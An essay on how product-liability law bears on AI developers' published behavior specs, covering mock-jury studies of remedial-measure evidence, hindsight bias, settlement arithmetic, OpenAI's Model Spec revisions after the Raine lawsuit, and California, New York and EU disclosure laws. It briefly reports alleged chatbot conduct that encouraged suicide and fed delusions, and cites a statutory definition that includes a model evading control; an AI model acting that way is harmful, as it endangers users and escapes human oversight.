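In 2026 a Connecticut landlord won a new trial in a negligence case about a staircase, according to Insurance Journal's *Landlord Harmed by Before/After Repair Photos Wins New Trial Over Negligence Claim* (2026). The plaintiff had offered photographs taken before and after repairs. The landlord complained that the trial court had reasoned that "if the stairs were repaired, then they were defective", and an appeals court agreed.

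Exclusionary rules such as Federal Rule 407 are based on the assumption that people find this inference hard to resist, but limiting instructions only work if jurors can resist it when a judge tells them to. Researchers have tested both assumptions on mock jurors, and the results give some idea of how much a revision could hurt a developer's case if the jury hears about it.

### The staircase and the snowboard

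The main study is by Bernard Chao, a law professor at the University of Denver, and his student Kylie Santos. *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters* (Chao 2019) describes two experiments with more than 1,700 mock jurors, whom the researchers recruited online and paid a few dollars each. Each juror watched one narrated slide presentation of about 16 minutes, in which a judge introduced the case, a lawyer for each side argued it, and the judge explained the law. The jurors then decided whether the defendant was liable. Those who found liability also set damages and decided whether the plaintiff's own carelessness (contributory negligence) should reduce them.

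In the staircase experiment, a woman fell on steep stairs in her apartment building and sued the landlord for negligence. There were five versions, each adding something to the one before:

1. The basic case.
2. The landlord argues that making the stairs safer was not feasible.
3. The plaintiff shows that the landlord later added a landing.
4. The judge gives a simple limiting instruction about the landing.
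5. The judge also explains the reason for the instruction, which is that the law wants to encourage people to fix problems.

In the other experiment, an injured snowboarder sued the manufacturer over the board's design. The manufacturer argued that it had made the board as safe as it could while still letting customers choose their own bindings. Later versions of the case added evidence of a safer redesign and then the same two kinds of instruction.

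| | Staircase (negligence) | Snowboard (design defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Later change disclosed | Plaintiff won more often | Plaintiff won more often, but the effect was smaller |
| Simple instruction added | Fewer liability findings, but not significantly | No apparent effect |
| Instruction with a reason added | Significantly fewer liability findings | Fewer liability findings, but not significantly |
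| Damages | No significant change | Lower after contributory negligence |

The increase in plaintiffs' wins was statistically significant in both experiments, so the basic worry about later safety changes is justified. But some of the increase may reflect good reasoning. The landlord had said that safer stairs were not feasible, and the landing showed that they were. Jurors who changed their minds for that reason were using the evidence as Rule 407 allows. In a California strict liability claim like the snowboarder's, jurors may also treat the redesign as evidence of a defect. The experiments therefore measure how much the evidence matters to jurors but not how often they misuse it.

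### Smaller awards in the snowboard case

Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* reports that, surprisingly, average damages in the snowboard case fell from $310,000 to $259,000 when jurors learned about the redesign, and contributory negligence rose from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, were .076 and .11, and researchers usually require a value below .05. Net damages, the amount left after the reduction for contributory negligence, did fall significantly (p = .04).

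If the percentages are average shares of the blame, the plaintiff's net award fell from roughly $214,000 to $140,000. The plaintiff's chance of winning would then have to rise by more than about half, for example from 40% to over 61%, for the redesign evidence to increase the manufacturer's expected payout. Chao also compared the versions by expected value, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the average recovery, and found no significant differences in the snowboard case. A real effect in either direction could have gone undetected, because the two experiments had fewer than 200 jurors per version on average and only those who found liability set damages.

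Chao suggests that jurors blame a manufacturer less if it improves its product, and therefore award less in damages. By law, compensation is supposed to depend on the plaintiff's injury, so jurors who did this were probably making a different mistake, which helped the defendant.

Another possible explanation is that the redesign evidence changes which jurors find liability. Suppose that without the evidence, 40 of 100 jurors find liability and award an average of $310,000. With it, ten more find liability, but they still have doubts and award an average of $55,000. The average award among jurors who find liability falls to $259,000, even though none of the original 40 has changed their award. In that case, the manufacturer gains no goodwill from the redesign, and its expected cost rises slightly.

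The staircase experiment did not show a significant effect on damages, which Chao speculates is because fixing stairs seems less admirable than redesigning a snowboard. *The Case for Scientific Jury Experiments*, a later article by Chao, Robertson and Yokum, states without qualification that evidence of later safety measures reduces damages. One significant result from two experiments is too little to support that claim. No replication appears to have been published.

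An AI developer should be especially careful about counting on later safety changes to reduce damages. Holland & Hart's *If It Ain't Broke, and You Fix It, Take Care with What* quotes the researchers' suspicion that damages fall only when the change makes the defendant "look like a good citizen". The Raines' lawyers have already called OpenAI's parental controls cosmetic, and a jury that agreed would have little reason to lower damages because of them.

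### Hindsight bias

Chao mentions only one earlier study of Rule 407 itself. Most related research concerns hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this in a negligence case with 76 Stanford undergraduates. A city had to decide whether to pay $100,000 a year for a drawbridge operator through the winter to prevent a flood that would cause $1 million in damage. The experimenters told participants that the precaution was worth taking only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. This is a standard cost-benefit test for negligence, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

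One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, before any flood, and 24% voted to hire the operator. Another group heard nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, and 58% held the city liable for not hiring one.

Hindsight bias hurts an AI developer whether or not it revises its spec, because jurors in an injury case know that somebody was harmed even if they never learn of the revision. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) cites research in which judges showed as much hindsight bias as mock jurors. This matters where judges decide negligence cases alone, as in England.

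A juror who learns of a later revision knows about a solution as well as the harm. Jurors in patent cases may face a similar problem when they have to decide whether an invention was obvious at the time, after they have seen it. Conklin reports that a 2006 study found hindsight bias in these decisions too, and that telling mock jurors to avoid hindsight did not help. If a developer wrote a rule in October against reinforcing delusions, the rule could likewise seem obvious to a juror deciding what the developer should have done in August.

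### Whether instructions work

Chao's results suggest that a simple limiting instruction has little effect. Also giving jurors the reason for the instruction seemed to work better in both experiments, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

The landing still affected liability even with the fuller instruction. Some effect was to be expected, since jurors could legitimately use the landing to decide whether safer stairs were feasible. A better test would compare these jurors with others who learned from another source, such as an expert or a neighboring building, that a safer design was feasible.

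Other research offers some support for giving jurors reasons. Conklin describes an experiment on lawsuits against auditors in which a short definition of hindsight bias had no effect on mock jurors, but a longer version worked. The longer version explained that jurors had information the auditors had lacked, and that using it against them was "inappropriate and unfair". However, some research suggests that telling people to ignore information can make them rely on it more.

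The timing of a warning about hindsight may also matter. Conklin warned half of 132 online participants about hindsight before they read about a political rally that led to two killings or a prank that caused a heart attack. On average, the warned participants estimated a 41.9% chance that the defendant's behavior would cause injury, compared with 56.0% among those who received no warning (p = .0069). By contrast, Kamin and Rachlinski's participants heard one warning after they learned of the flood but before the testimony, and another at the end. The warnings made almost no difference, and 56% still found the city liable.

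Conklin's result is encouraging, but he had no comparison group that estimated the risk without knowing the outcome, so the warning may have corrected the bias or may only have prompted people to give lower numbers. He also asked about the likelihood of injury rather than about liability, and he did not tell participants about a later safety measure.

Jurors may not get even the simple instruction. According to Advocate Magazine, California judges have no duty to give one unless a party asks, and if the defense does not object to the evidence, jurors may use it for any purpose. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts advises judges to tell jurors, on request, that they cannot treat a later repair as an admission of fault. This instruction gives no reason, so it resembles the one that had little effect in Chao's experiments. A developer's lawyers would be wise to ask the judge to explain the rule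 as well.

### From a staircase to a spec

A spec revision could be less persuasive to jurors than a repair. They can see from a photograph that a landing shortens a fall, but they can't tell from a new sentence in a spec whether it would have changed what a model said in the two-hundredth message of a conversation. However, a spec states obligations, so a sentence saying that the model "should not" encourage delusions may seem more like an admission of fault than a landing does. The snowboard redesign affected liability less than the landing did, which might mean that jurors are more cautious about complicated products. This is only a guess, because the two cases also differed in the type of claim, the defendant and the defense.

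Jurors in both experiments learned about one change. A developer might publish forty changes in one release, and its lawyers could show jurors the other thirty-nine to argue that revision is routine. Nobody knows whether this would help the developer or just make the relevant change easier to remember. Researchers could find out by giving all mock jurors the same chat log, then showing some of them only the relevant change and others the whole release.

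Such an experiment should also include jurors who are told that the developer did nothing. Chao compared jurors who heard about a later change with jurors who heard nothing about what the defendant did later. But if a developer leaves a dangerous model alone, the plaintiff's lawyer may try to tell the jury. Holland & Hart write that fixing a problem suggests the defendant could have acted earlier, while leaving it alone suggests the defendant does not care about public safety. If jurors punish inaction more than a late fix, the revision would help the developer even though it looks harmful in Chao's comparison.

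Real trials also differ from experiments in ways that could weaken or strengthen the effects. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) cautions against premature conclusions about the bias. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in verdicts to the evidence, but *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* notes that omitting cross-examination can make the results a poorer guide to real trials. Chao's short presentations consisted of lawyers' arguments. In a real trial, an engineer could spend a day explaining why the later rule was hard to implement, and the plaintiff's lawyer could spend another day attacking that explanation.

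Mock jurors in these studies also decided alone. Discussion might correct a bad inference, if one juror reminds the others of the judge's instruction. It might also magnify a small change in individual opinion. If evidence of a revision increased the share of potential jurors who favor the plaintiff from 45% to 55%, the chance that a randomly chosen jury of twelve starts with a majority for the plaintiff would double, from 26% to 53%. Chao and colleagues, who run a consulting firm that sells online jury experiments, warn that group discussion often makes people's views more extreme. They give this as a reason to test individuals, but it is also a reason for caution in predicting a jury's verdict from individual votes.

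A separate problem is that potential jurors may read about a published revision before the trial. Chao and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 1,000 mock jurors decided the same medical malpractice case, half of them after reading an article highly prejudicial to the doctor. Nine in ten of these readers said the article would not affect their verdict, yet they were more than twice as likely to find for the plaintiff. A changelog is much less inflammatory than that article, but a news story with a headline such as "OpenAI admits chatbot fed delusions" might not be. When judges ask potential jurors whether they can set such a story aside, some may sincerely but wrongly say yes.

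### How jury verdicts affect settlements

Few cases reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. Her claim is worth $400,000 before costs, so she should accept anything above $300,000, and the developer should be willing to pay up to $500,000. If a revision would raise her chance of winning to 50%, the range becomes $400,000 to $600,000. The developer will probably pay about $100,000 more to settle, even though no juror sees the revision.

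Uncertainty about whether the judge will admit the revision as evidence reduces this effect. If the chance of admission is 50%, the revision adds about $50,000 to the value of the claim. Lower damages would also reduce the effect. If jurors who heard about the revision awarded $800,000 instead of $1 million, a 50% chance of winning would be worth $400,000, the same as before the revision.

Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics*, propose showing shortened cases to hundreds of online jurors so that both sides can negotiate from the same estimate. They argue that each side otherwise tends to be too optimistic. Without such a test, the settlement price depends on how lawyers expect jurors to react. If a developer's lawyers overestimate the damage from a revision, the developer may pay too much to settle, or the lawyers may advise against publishing the next revision,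 even if the first would have had little effect on real jurors.

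## The developer's choice: revise and publish, revise in private, or leave the rule alone

Suppose ten people have sued a developer over the same fault in its model. Each claim is worth $5 million if the plaintiff wins, and each plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning. The developer's engineers have drafted a stricter rule for its behavior specification. Its lawyers expect the plaintiffs' chances to rise to 50% if they can use the revision as evidence. To estimate what the revision would cost in these claims, the lawyers multiply the number of claims by the rise in the chance of losing and by the damages:

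10 × 0.10 × $5 million = $5 million

The stricter rule would also prevent some injuries that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. If it averts $8 million in future liability, the developer gains $3 million by adopting it and will do so even though the plaintiffs benefit. If it averts $4 million, the developer loses $1 million and will adopt it only if courts exclude the evidence. In this invented example, excluding the evidence can change the decision only for revisions that avert some future liability, but less than $5 million.

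A revision may avert little liability because it prevents few injuries, or because few of the people it protects could have won in court. A rule against encouraging emotional reliance might keep thousands of users from becoming lonelier, but hardly any of them could prove an injury that a court would compensate, so the developer's lawyers would value that benefit at close to zero. Ault's prediction that mass producers will fix defects anyway is least reliable for such revisions.

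Excluding the evidence also has drawbacks. In this example, it saves the developer $5 million by making ten injured people less likely to win their cases. If the revision is good evidence that the earlier model was defective, some of them will lose when they should have won. Developers would also have less reason to write the original rule carefully.

### What secrecy saves

The developer could also revise the rule without publishing the change. Suppose the plaintiffs would find a private revision through discovery 80% of the time. Secrecy would then reduce the expected cost in the ten claims from $5 million to $4 million. The table compares each choice with leaving the rule alone.

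| Future liability averted | Revise and publish | Revise in private | Revise and publish, evidence excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | +$3 million | +$4 million | +$8 million |
| $4.5 million | −$0.5 million | +$0.5 million | +$4.5 million |
| $4 million | −$1 million | $0 | +$4 million |
| $2 million | −$3 million | −$2 million | +$2 million |

Only revisions that avert between $4 million and $5 million depend on secrecy. The developer would make the revision that averts $8 million with or without secrecy, so it only has to decide whether publishing that revision is worth $1 million.

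In explaining its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI says that it has made many changes because of public feedback, and that a public text helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". It also uses the document to coordinate its research, product, policy and legal staff. A developer that revised its specification in private would have to circulate the secret version among the same kinds of staff while keeping a public version that no longer matched it.

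The saving depends heavily on the 80% chance that plaintiffs find a private revision. If most cases settle before plaintiffs see any internal documents, that chance might be only 50%, and secrecy would save $2.5 million.

### Lawsuits that start with a public text

The calculation so far covers only people who have already sued. Suppose the public text also helps two more injured users plead a case before discovery, each with a 50% chance of winning $5 million. That adds $5 million to the expected cost of publishing, five times what secrecy saves in the pending claims. Some of those users would probably have sued anyway based on their chat logs, so the actual increase should be smaller.

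A revision can also raise the damages if it helps to show intentional misconduct, as the Raines' lawyers hope the Model Spec's revisions will. In the example, each claim was worth 40% of $5 million, or $2 million, before the revision. If the revision raises the chance of winning to 50% and the damages to $6 million, each claim is worth $3 million. The added exposure across ten claims is then $10 million, instead of the $5 million added by the higher chance of winning alone. But the Raines rely on revisions that they say weakened a safeguard, and a stricter rule adopted after an injury is much weaker evidence of intent to harm.

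### The cost of hiding a revision or shelving it

The $1 million saving does not include the risk of punitive damages, which a jury may award if it learns that a company found a danger, quietly changed its rules and told nobody. If discovery exposes the revision 80% of the time, and the secrecy then adds an average of $125,000 to the expected cost of each of the ten claims, the developer loses the whole saving. Keeping a rule private does not by itself conceal a danger, and plenty of companies have unpublished manuals. The risk is greatest when internal messages show that the company withheld a rule because it feared lawsuits.

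Leaving the rule alone has a similar cost. Suppose revising it would cost the developer $5 million and prevent two future injuries, each leading to a $5 million claim with a 40% chance of success. The revision would avert only $4 million in expected liability, so the developer shelves it, and the injuries happen. In discovery, the new plaintiffs find an email from a manager who wanted to wait until the pending cases were over. Each claim's chance of success rises to 60%, which raises the developer's expected liability to $6 million. If the developer had anticipated this, it would have revised the rule.

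This pressure to act depends on the developer knowing about the problem and leaving a record of it, such as an email, that plaintiffs could find. A developer that never investigated has no such record.

### Reasons not to investigate

Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort liability gives AI developers a reason to avoid investigating and disclosing risks. He makes this argument even though he largely defends negligence law as a way of governing AI.

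Ramakrishnan's argument starts from market pressure. A company that studies its product's dangers may attract bad publicity and unwanted scrutiny even if nobody sues. Lawsuits make this worse, because the study may help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that the company knew can also expose it to punitive damages. The company can cite the same study as evidence of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan thinks that compiling it "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys".

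Much of the earlier scholarship Ramakrishnan draws on concerns toxic substances. He cites Wendy Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* for the perverse incentives created by the rule that plaintiffs must prove causation. A plaintiff with cancer has to show that a manufacturer's chemical caused it, which may be impossible if the manufacturer never studied whether the chemical causes cancer. Also in 1997, Margaret Berger explained why a company might rationally decide that "it is not in the corporation's best interest to test and disclose".

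A developer has a similar choice about delusions. It could follow several thousand users for a year to learn whether long conversations with its model make delusions worse. If they do, the finding would help it write a better rule, but would also give every plaintiff with a similar injury the evidence on causation that is now hardest to get. The revised rule would reveal much less. A developer worried about helping plaintiffs could revise its spec as a precaution and never run the study.

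Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for other dangerous products. Regulators can require chemical companies and carmakers to test their products or report what they find, which offsets some of the incentive to stay ignorant. AI developers face far fewer such requirements. They also hold most of the expertise needed to understand their models, so it is unclear who else can look for a danger if they do not.

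He presents this as an argument about incentives and does not measure how often AI companies have declined to run a test. He warns against assuming that narrow self-interest drives everything these companies do, but sees no reason to think they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

OpenAI's defense shows that disclosure can help a developer in court. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, the company argued that GPT-4o had passed its safety testing, "as shown by the safety scorecard OpenAI publicly releases". The family cited a later published test on which the same model did badly. A developer therefore has a reason to publish the tests its models pass and withhold the others. That strategy would work less well if people began to assume that unpublished results were bad.

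### Why strict liability is only a partial cure

Under strict liability, plaintiffs do not have to prove carelessness, so a record of what the developer knew should matter less. The developer might then have less reason to avoid creating one.

Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to doubt this. Knowledge would still affect punitive damages, and juries would probably still award more for pain and suffering against a company that had behaved badly. Legislators could abolish both kinds of award, but he argues that compensation for measurable losses is often too small on its own to make companies careful enough.

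He also objects that strict liability makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer. In a negligence case, a company that learns its model caused an injury can still argue that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability it doesn't have that defense, so it has more to gain from making sure nobody can trace the harm to its model.

He illustrates this with a developer choosing how to release a model that criminals could use for cyberattacks. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs, and a victim may be able to prove which model the attacker used. If anyone can download the model, there may be no such record. The riskier release therefore exposes the developer to less legal risk under both negligence and strict liability. But in a negligence case, a jury could find the developer careless for choosing that release, which creates a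 deterrent that strict liability removes.

Under a negligence standard, a company's lawyers also have a better argument for safety to make to executives, because good testing and safeguards may help the company win in court. Under strict liability, careful work still helps by preventing injuries, but it is no defense once somebody has been hurt.

Very large harms weaken the incentive further, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 1% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. It could halve the risk by spending another $40 million. That would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million, or 0.5% of the $5 billion it can lose. Under strict liability, a purely self-interested company would not spend the money. Under negligence, it would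 have a further reason to, because the extra care might persuade a jury that it was not at fault.

Fear of lawsuits is therefore a poor predictor of how a developer will handle spec rules on subjects such as biological weapons. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on AI policy, adds that managers tend to ignore such extreme risks instead of paying to reduce them. If so, excluding revisions from evidence would also do little to encourage developers to improve these rules, because liability barely influenced them in the first place.

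### Changing what plaintiffs have to prove

Ramakrishnan prefers to adapt negligence law. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging suicide, he would let the case go to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

This would probably make spec revisions less important, because a plaintiff who can rely on the chat log gains less from a later rule. In the ten-claim example, the revision might raise the plaintiff's chance of winning from 55% to 60%, instead of from 40% to 50%, so it would add $2.5 million to the developer's expected liability instead of $5 million. The developer's total expected liability after the revision would still be higher, at $30 million instead of $25 million.

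The proposal could also give published specs a new use in court. One test Ramakrishnan suggests is whether the model violated a clear safety expectation held by its users or other people. A plaintiff would naturally cite the developer's public rule to show that such an expectation was reasonable.

He also considers legislation to penalize silence directly. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or to take reasonable steps to do so. Another proposal would penalize a developer after a catastrophe if it had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was already using.

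Under the disclosure penalty, hiding an incident could cost a developer more than it saved. But the penalty applies only to hiding the incident, so a developer could report that its model had encouraged a delusion and still keep the new rule private. The penalty for ignoring a competitor's precaution would make published specs more useful to plaintiffs, who could use one company's spec to find precautions another had left out. It would also give companies a shared interest in describing their precautions vaguely.

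Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would fully offset the incentive to avoid looking for risks, and concludes that governments should require developers to investigate.

### The case that documentation lowers exposure

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Catastrophic Liability*. They argue that documenting safety work and being open about it reduces responsible developers' liability by helping them prove they took care. They also expect it to make legal exposure more predictable, which should matter to insurers and investors.

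Kierans and colleagues draw their most direct evidence from nuclear power. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and found that good records of how a company governs its risks can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also point to aviation, where developers must document their software throughout its life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that these requirements helped the industry innovate by reducing legal uncertainty.

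These comparisons have limits. American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, and aviation regulators require the documentation, so a company gives up little by keeping records that its competitors must also keep. An AI developer deciding whether to publish a voluntary spec has no liability cap, and a competitor may publish nothing.

Kierans and colleagues also recognize that public commitments can hurt a company that does not keep them. They argue that a developer who acknowledges a serious risk and endorses a safety standard strengthens the case that reasonable care requires meeting that standard. Their example is a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommends a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They think many leading developers lack such a plan and could already be negligent.

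Saying less would not necessarily protect those developers. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a developer could not defend a missing safeguard merely by showing that its competitors lacked it too.

They disagree with Ramakrishnan less than it first appears, since he accepts that diligence can be a defense and they accept that a broken commitment can be evidence of fault. The effect on the developer depends on how often each happens. Suppose a developer expects 20 future claims of $5 million each, and its published record of careful revision lowers each plaintiff's chance of winning by five percentage points. That saves an expected $5 million, which offsets the cost of the revision in the ten pending claims.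 If the model often breaks the published rule, the same record could raise the future plaintiffs' chances instead.

The benefit of a good record also comes later and is harder to estimate. A developer's lawyers can name the ten plaintiffs who will use a revision against it next year, but not the twenty whose claims the revision may help to defeat in 2029. Cautious lawyers may therefore give the pending claims too much weight.

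### What developers published after Raine

If lawsuits strongly discouraged publication, developers should have published less after August 2025, when the Raines sued. The main releases suggest the opposite.

| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | OpenAI adds Model Spec principles for agents and changes its approach to refusals |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI extends the self-harm section to delusions and mania, and adds a section on emotional reliance |
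| December 18, 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude |
| March 25, 2026 | OpenAI publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI clarifies how models should relate to teenagers, and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits |
| September 2026 | Microsoft publishes its own rulebook |
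| October 29, 2026 | OpenAI reorganizes the Model Spec around five values |

Several of these releases dealt with the subjects of the lawsuits. In the September revision, published 17 days after the Raines sued, OpenAI replaced its earlier refusal style with "safe completion", which it expected to produce more helpful answers near safety boundaries. The Raines were about to argue that ChatGPT should simply have refused to talk about suicide, so a lawyer trying to minimize legal liability would hardly have made the change then.

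Under the December principles, ChatGPT should refuse to join teenagers in self-harm roleplay or help them conceal harm, and should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company showed the principles before release to outside experts, including the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft. That review could be useful evidence of care, but it also means that people outside the company hold documents a plaintiff might request.

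OpenAI published more explanation than it had promised. Before the suit, it had stopped writing a blog post for every update, but its release notes for October and December 2025 both link to one. In March 2026, with a dozen coordinated suits pending, OpenAI released its compliance tests, including failures, in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026).

Other companies did not retreat from publishing either. According to Ramakrishnan, a complaint filed in December 2025 alleged that Microsoft had approved the release of GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Microsoft published its rulebook nine months later. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) reported in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that by November 2026 frontier developers around the world had begun publishing specs, despite having little independent guidance on how to write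 them.

### Text that became vaguer or disappeared

The October 2026 release is the best place to look for signs of retreat, because OpenAI removed a good deal of text. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found that OpenAI had removed whole sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He also found that OpenAI's explanation of what root-level rules are for now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law.

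The change in emphasis is the one a plaintiff in an injury case might notice. But Mowshowitz found the company's red lines, its most fundamental prohibitions, unchanged, and he considered the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Most of the deleted guidance concerned style, which injured users rarely sue over, so the company was probably not editing mainly to avoid liability.

Some deletions also have a technical explanation. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that some rules existed to compensate for models that could not work out the right behavior themselves, and that such rules were becoming less necessary. The August revision had already removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering.

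Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what the model should do in difficult cases. If he is right, the document is less useful to engineers and to a plaintiff whose case depends on a difficult conversation. He did not suggest that lawyers were responsible, and the developer may have chosen those examples because they are easier to write.

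The wording of the December 2025 release is perhaps more suggestive. OpenAI presented the principles for teenagers as an update that "clarifies" how its existing rules apply, and said that they had guided its work on teen safety "to date". Lawyers might well prefer this to an announcement that the company had tightened its rules after a teenager's death. But if the new text only clarified existing rules, a plaintiff could argue that Federal Rule 407 does not protect it, and that OpenAI had failed to follow principles it already had.

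### Statements about legal risk

OpenAI has acknowledged that its lawyers help review the Model Spec. It has also stated that the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions because its purpose is to make the most important decisions understandable. Neither statement identifies a passage that the company removed or softened because of a lawsuit.

In a statement about the Raine case, OpenAI said that, because the material was sensitive, it had limited the evidence it cited publicly and had given the court Adam's chat transcripts under seal. This decision concerned a court filing and did not involve the rules for its models.

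If liability had shaped a spec, the developer would probably not say so publicly. Lawyers usually give advice about liability in confidence, and a company that announced it had withheld a safety rule to avoid lawsuits would give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

### Why continued publication is not proof

OpenAI's revisions are strong evidence that lawsuits don't stop developers from publishing stricter rules. They are weaker evidence that lawsuits had no effect, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have published without the lawsuits. It might have released the October 2025 text in September, or included the test results that prompted it.

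The lawsuits also gave OpenAI new reasons to publish. After a widely reported death, parents and politicians wanted to know what the company was doing to protect teenagers, and publishing its rules was one way to tell them. If legal risk also discouraged publication, OpenAI could have published more overall while being more guarded about what it wrote.

The legal risk of publishing a revision also depends on its subject. By October 2025, the Raines already had chat logs and records of hundreds of moderation flags to show what OpenAI knew about self-harm, so another public rule on the subject added little to their case. In the earlier calculation, the rule may have raised OpenAI's chance of losing by one or two percentage points instead of ten, while the future injuries to prevent were serious. Publishing a rule is riskier when nobody has sued over the danger it addresses, because the rule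 may be the first public sign that the company knew about it. Any deterrent effect should therefore be strongest on subjects that have not yet reached court, though the changelog will not show rules that a company decided not to write.

Gaps between releases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. OpenAI's release notes list no Model Spec update between December 18, 2025, and August 18, 2026, while lawsuits against the company multiplied. Legal caution could explain the eight-month pause, but so could work on the large October rewrite. Nine months also passed between the first two versions, before the Raines sued.

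Internal records would be more informative. Discovery in the coordinated cases may show when staff proposed each rule, when the model began to follow it, and what lawyers removed, although OpenAI will probably claim that much of the legal advice is privileged. Researchers could also compare how fully developers explained revisions before and after August 2025, both on subjects that have led to lawsuits and on subjects that have not. If explanations became shorter mainly where legal risk had grown, that would be better evidence of deterrence than a count of releases.

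## Laws that compel publication and laws that keep safety records out of court

Every release of a behavior spec since the Raines sued has been voluntary, so developers can stop publishing. Legislators who worry about this can require publication, or they can protect developers from having the published material used against them in court. California, New York and the EU have chosen to require publication, though mostly of documents other than behavior specs. Congress has long taken the second approach with records on dangerous roads, air accidents and medical errors.

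### Safety frameworks in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies mainly to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it and review it at least once a year. It must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the framework.

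The same duties would be very useful to a plaintiff if they applied to a spec. But the framework covers only catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A suicide after months of chatbot conversations does not qualify. More than 50 such suicides would not qualify either, because each would be a separate incident.

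SB 53 therefore does not require a developer to publish its behavior spec. The spec and the framework can overlap, since the framework must describe how the developer reduces catastrophic risks, and training a model to refuse help with nerve agents is one way to do that. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, though a short list would probably be enough.

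The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was pending.

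A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. In this respect the law is stricter than *Wright*, under which a store was not negligent merely because it broke its own manual. The rule also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks.

SB 53 does not limit what plaintiffs can do with these documents. The California Legislature wrote that the new duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", so a negligence plaintiff can offer a framework as evidence under the ordinary rules. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to get them from the government, but a plaintiff can still request the developer's copy in discovery. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years, and a court could order them to produce it.

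New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes with a justification. Its maximum penalty is higher, at $3 million for repeat violations. The Act leaves existing remedies intact and gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of it.

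A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce some of these duties and may consider additional publication requirements. It could conceivably ask for behavior specs, but it would have to connect the request to the Act's purpose of preventing catastrophes.

### The EU Code and the private spec

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, applies to behavior specifications. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models by the time it releases the model. The report must include a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, covering the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives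 before a conversation starts).

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) notes that the Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their own measures compare with an adequate code.

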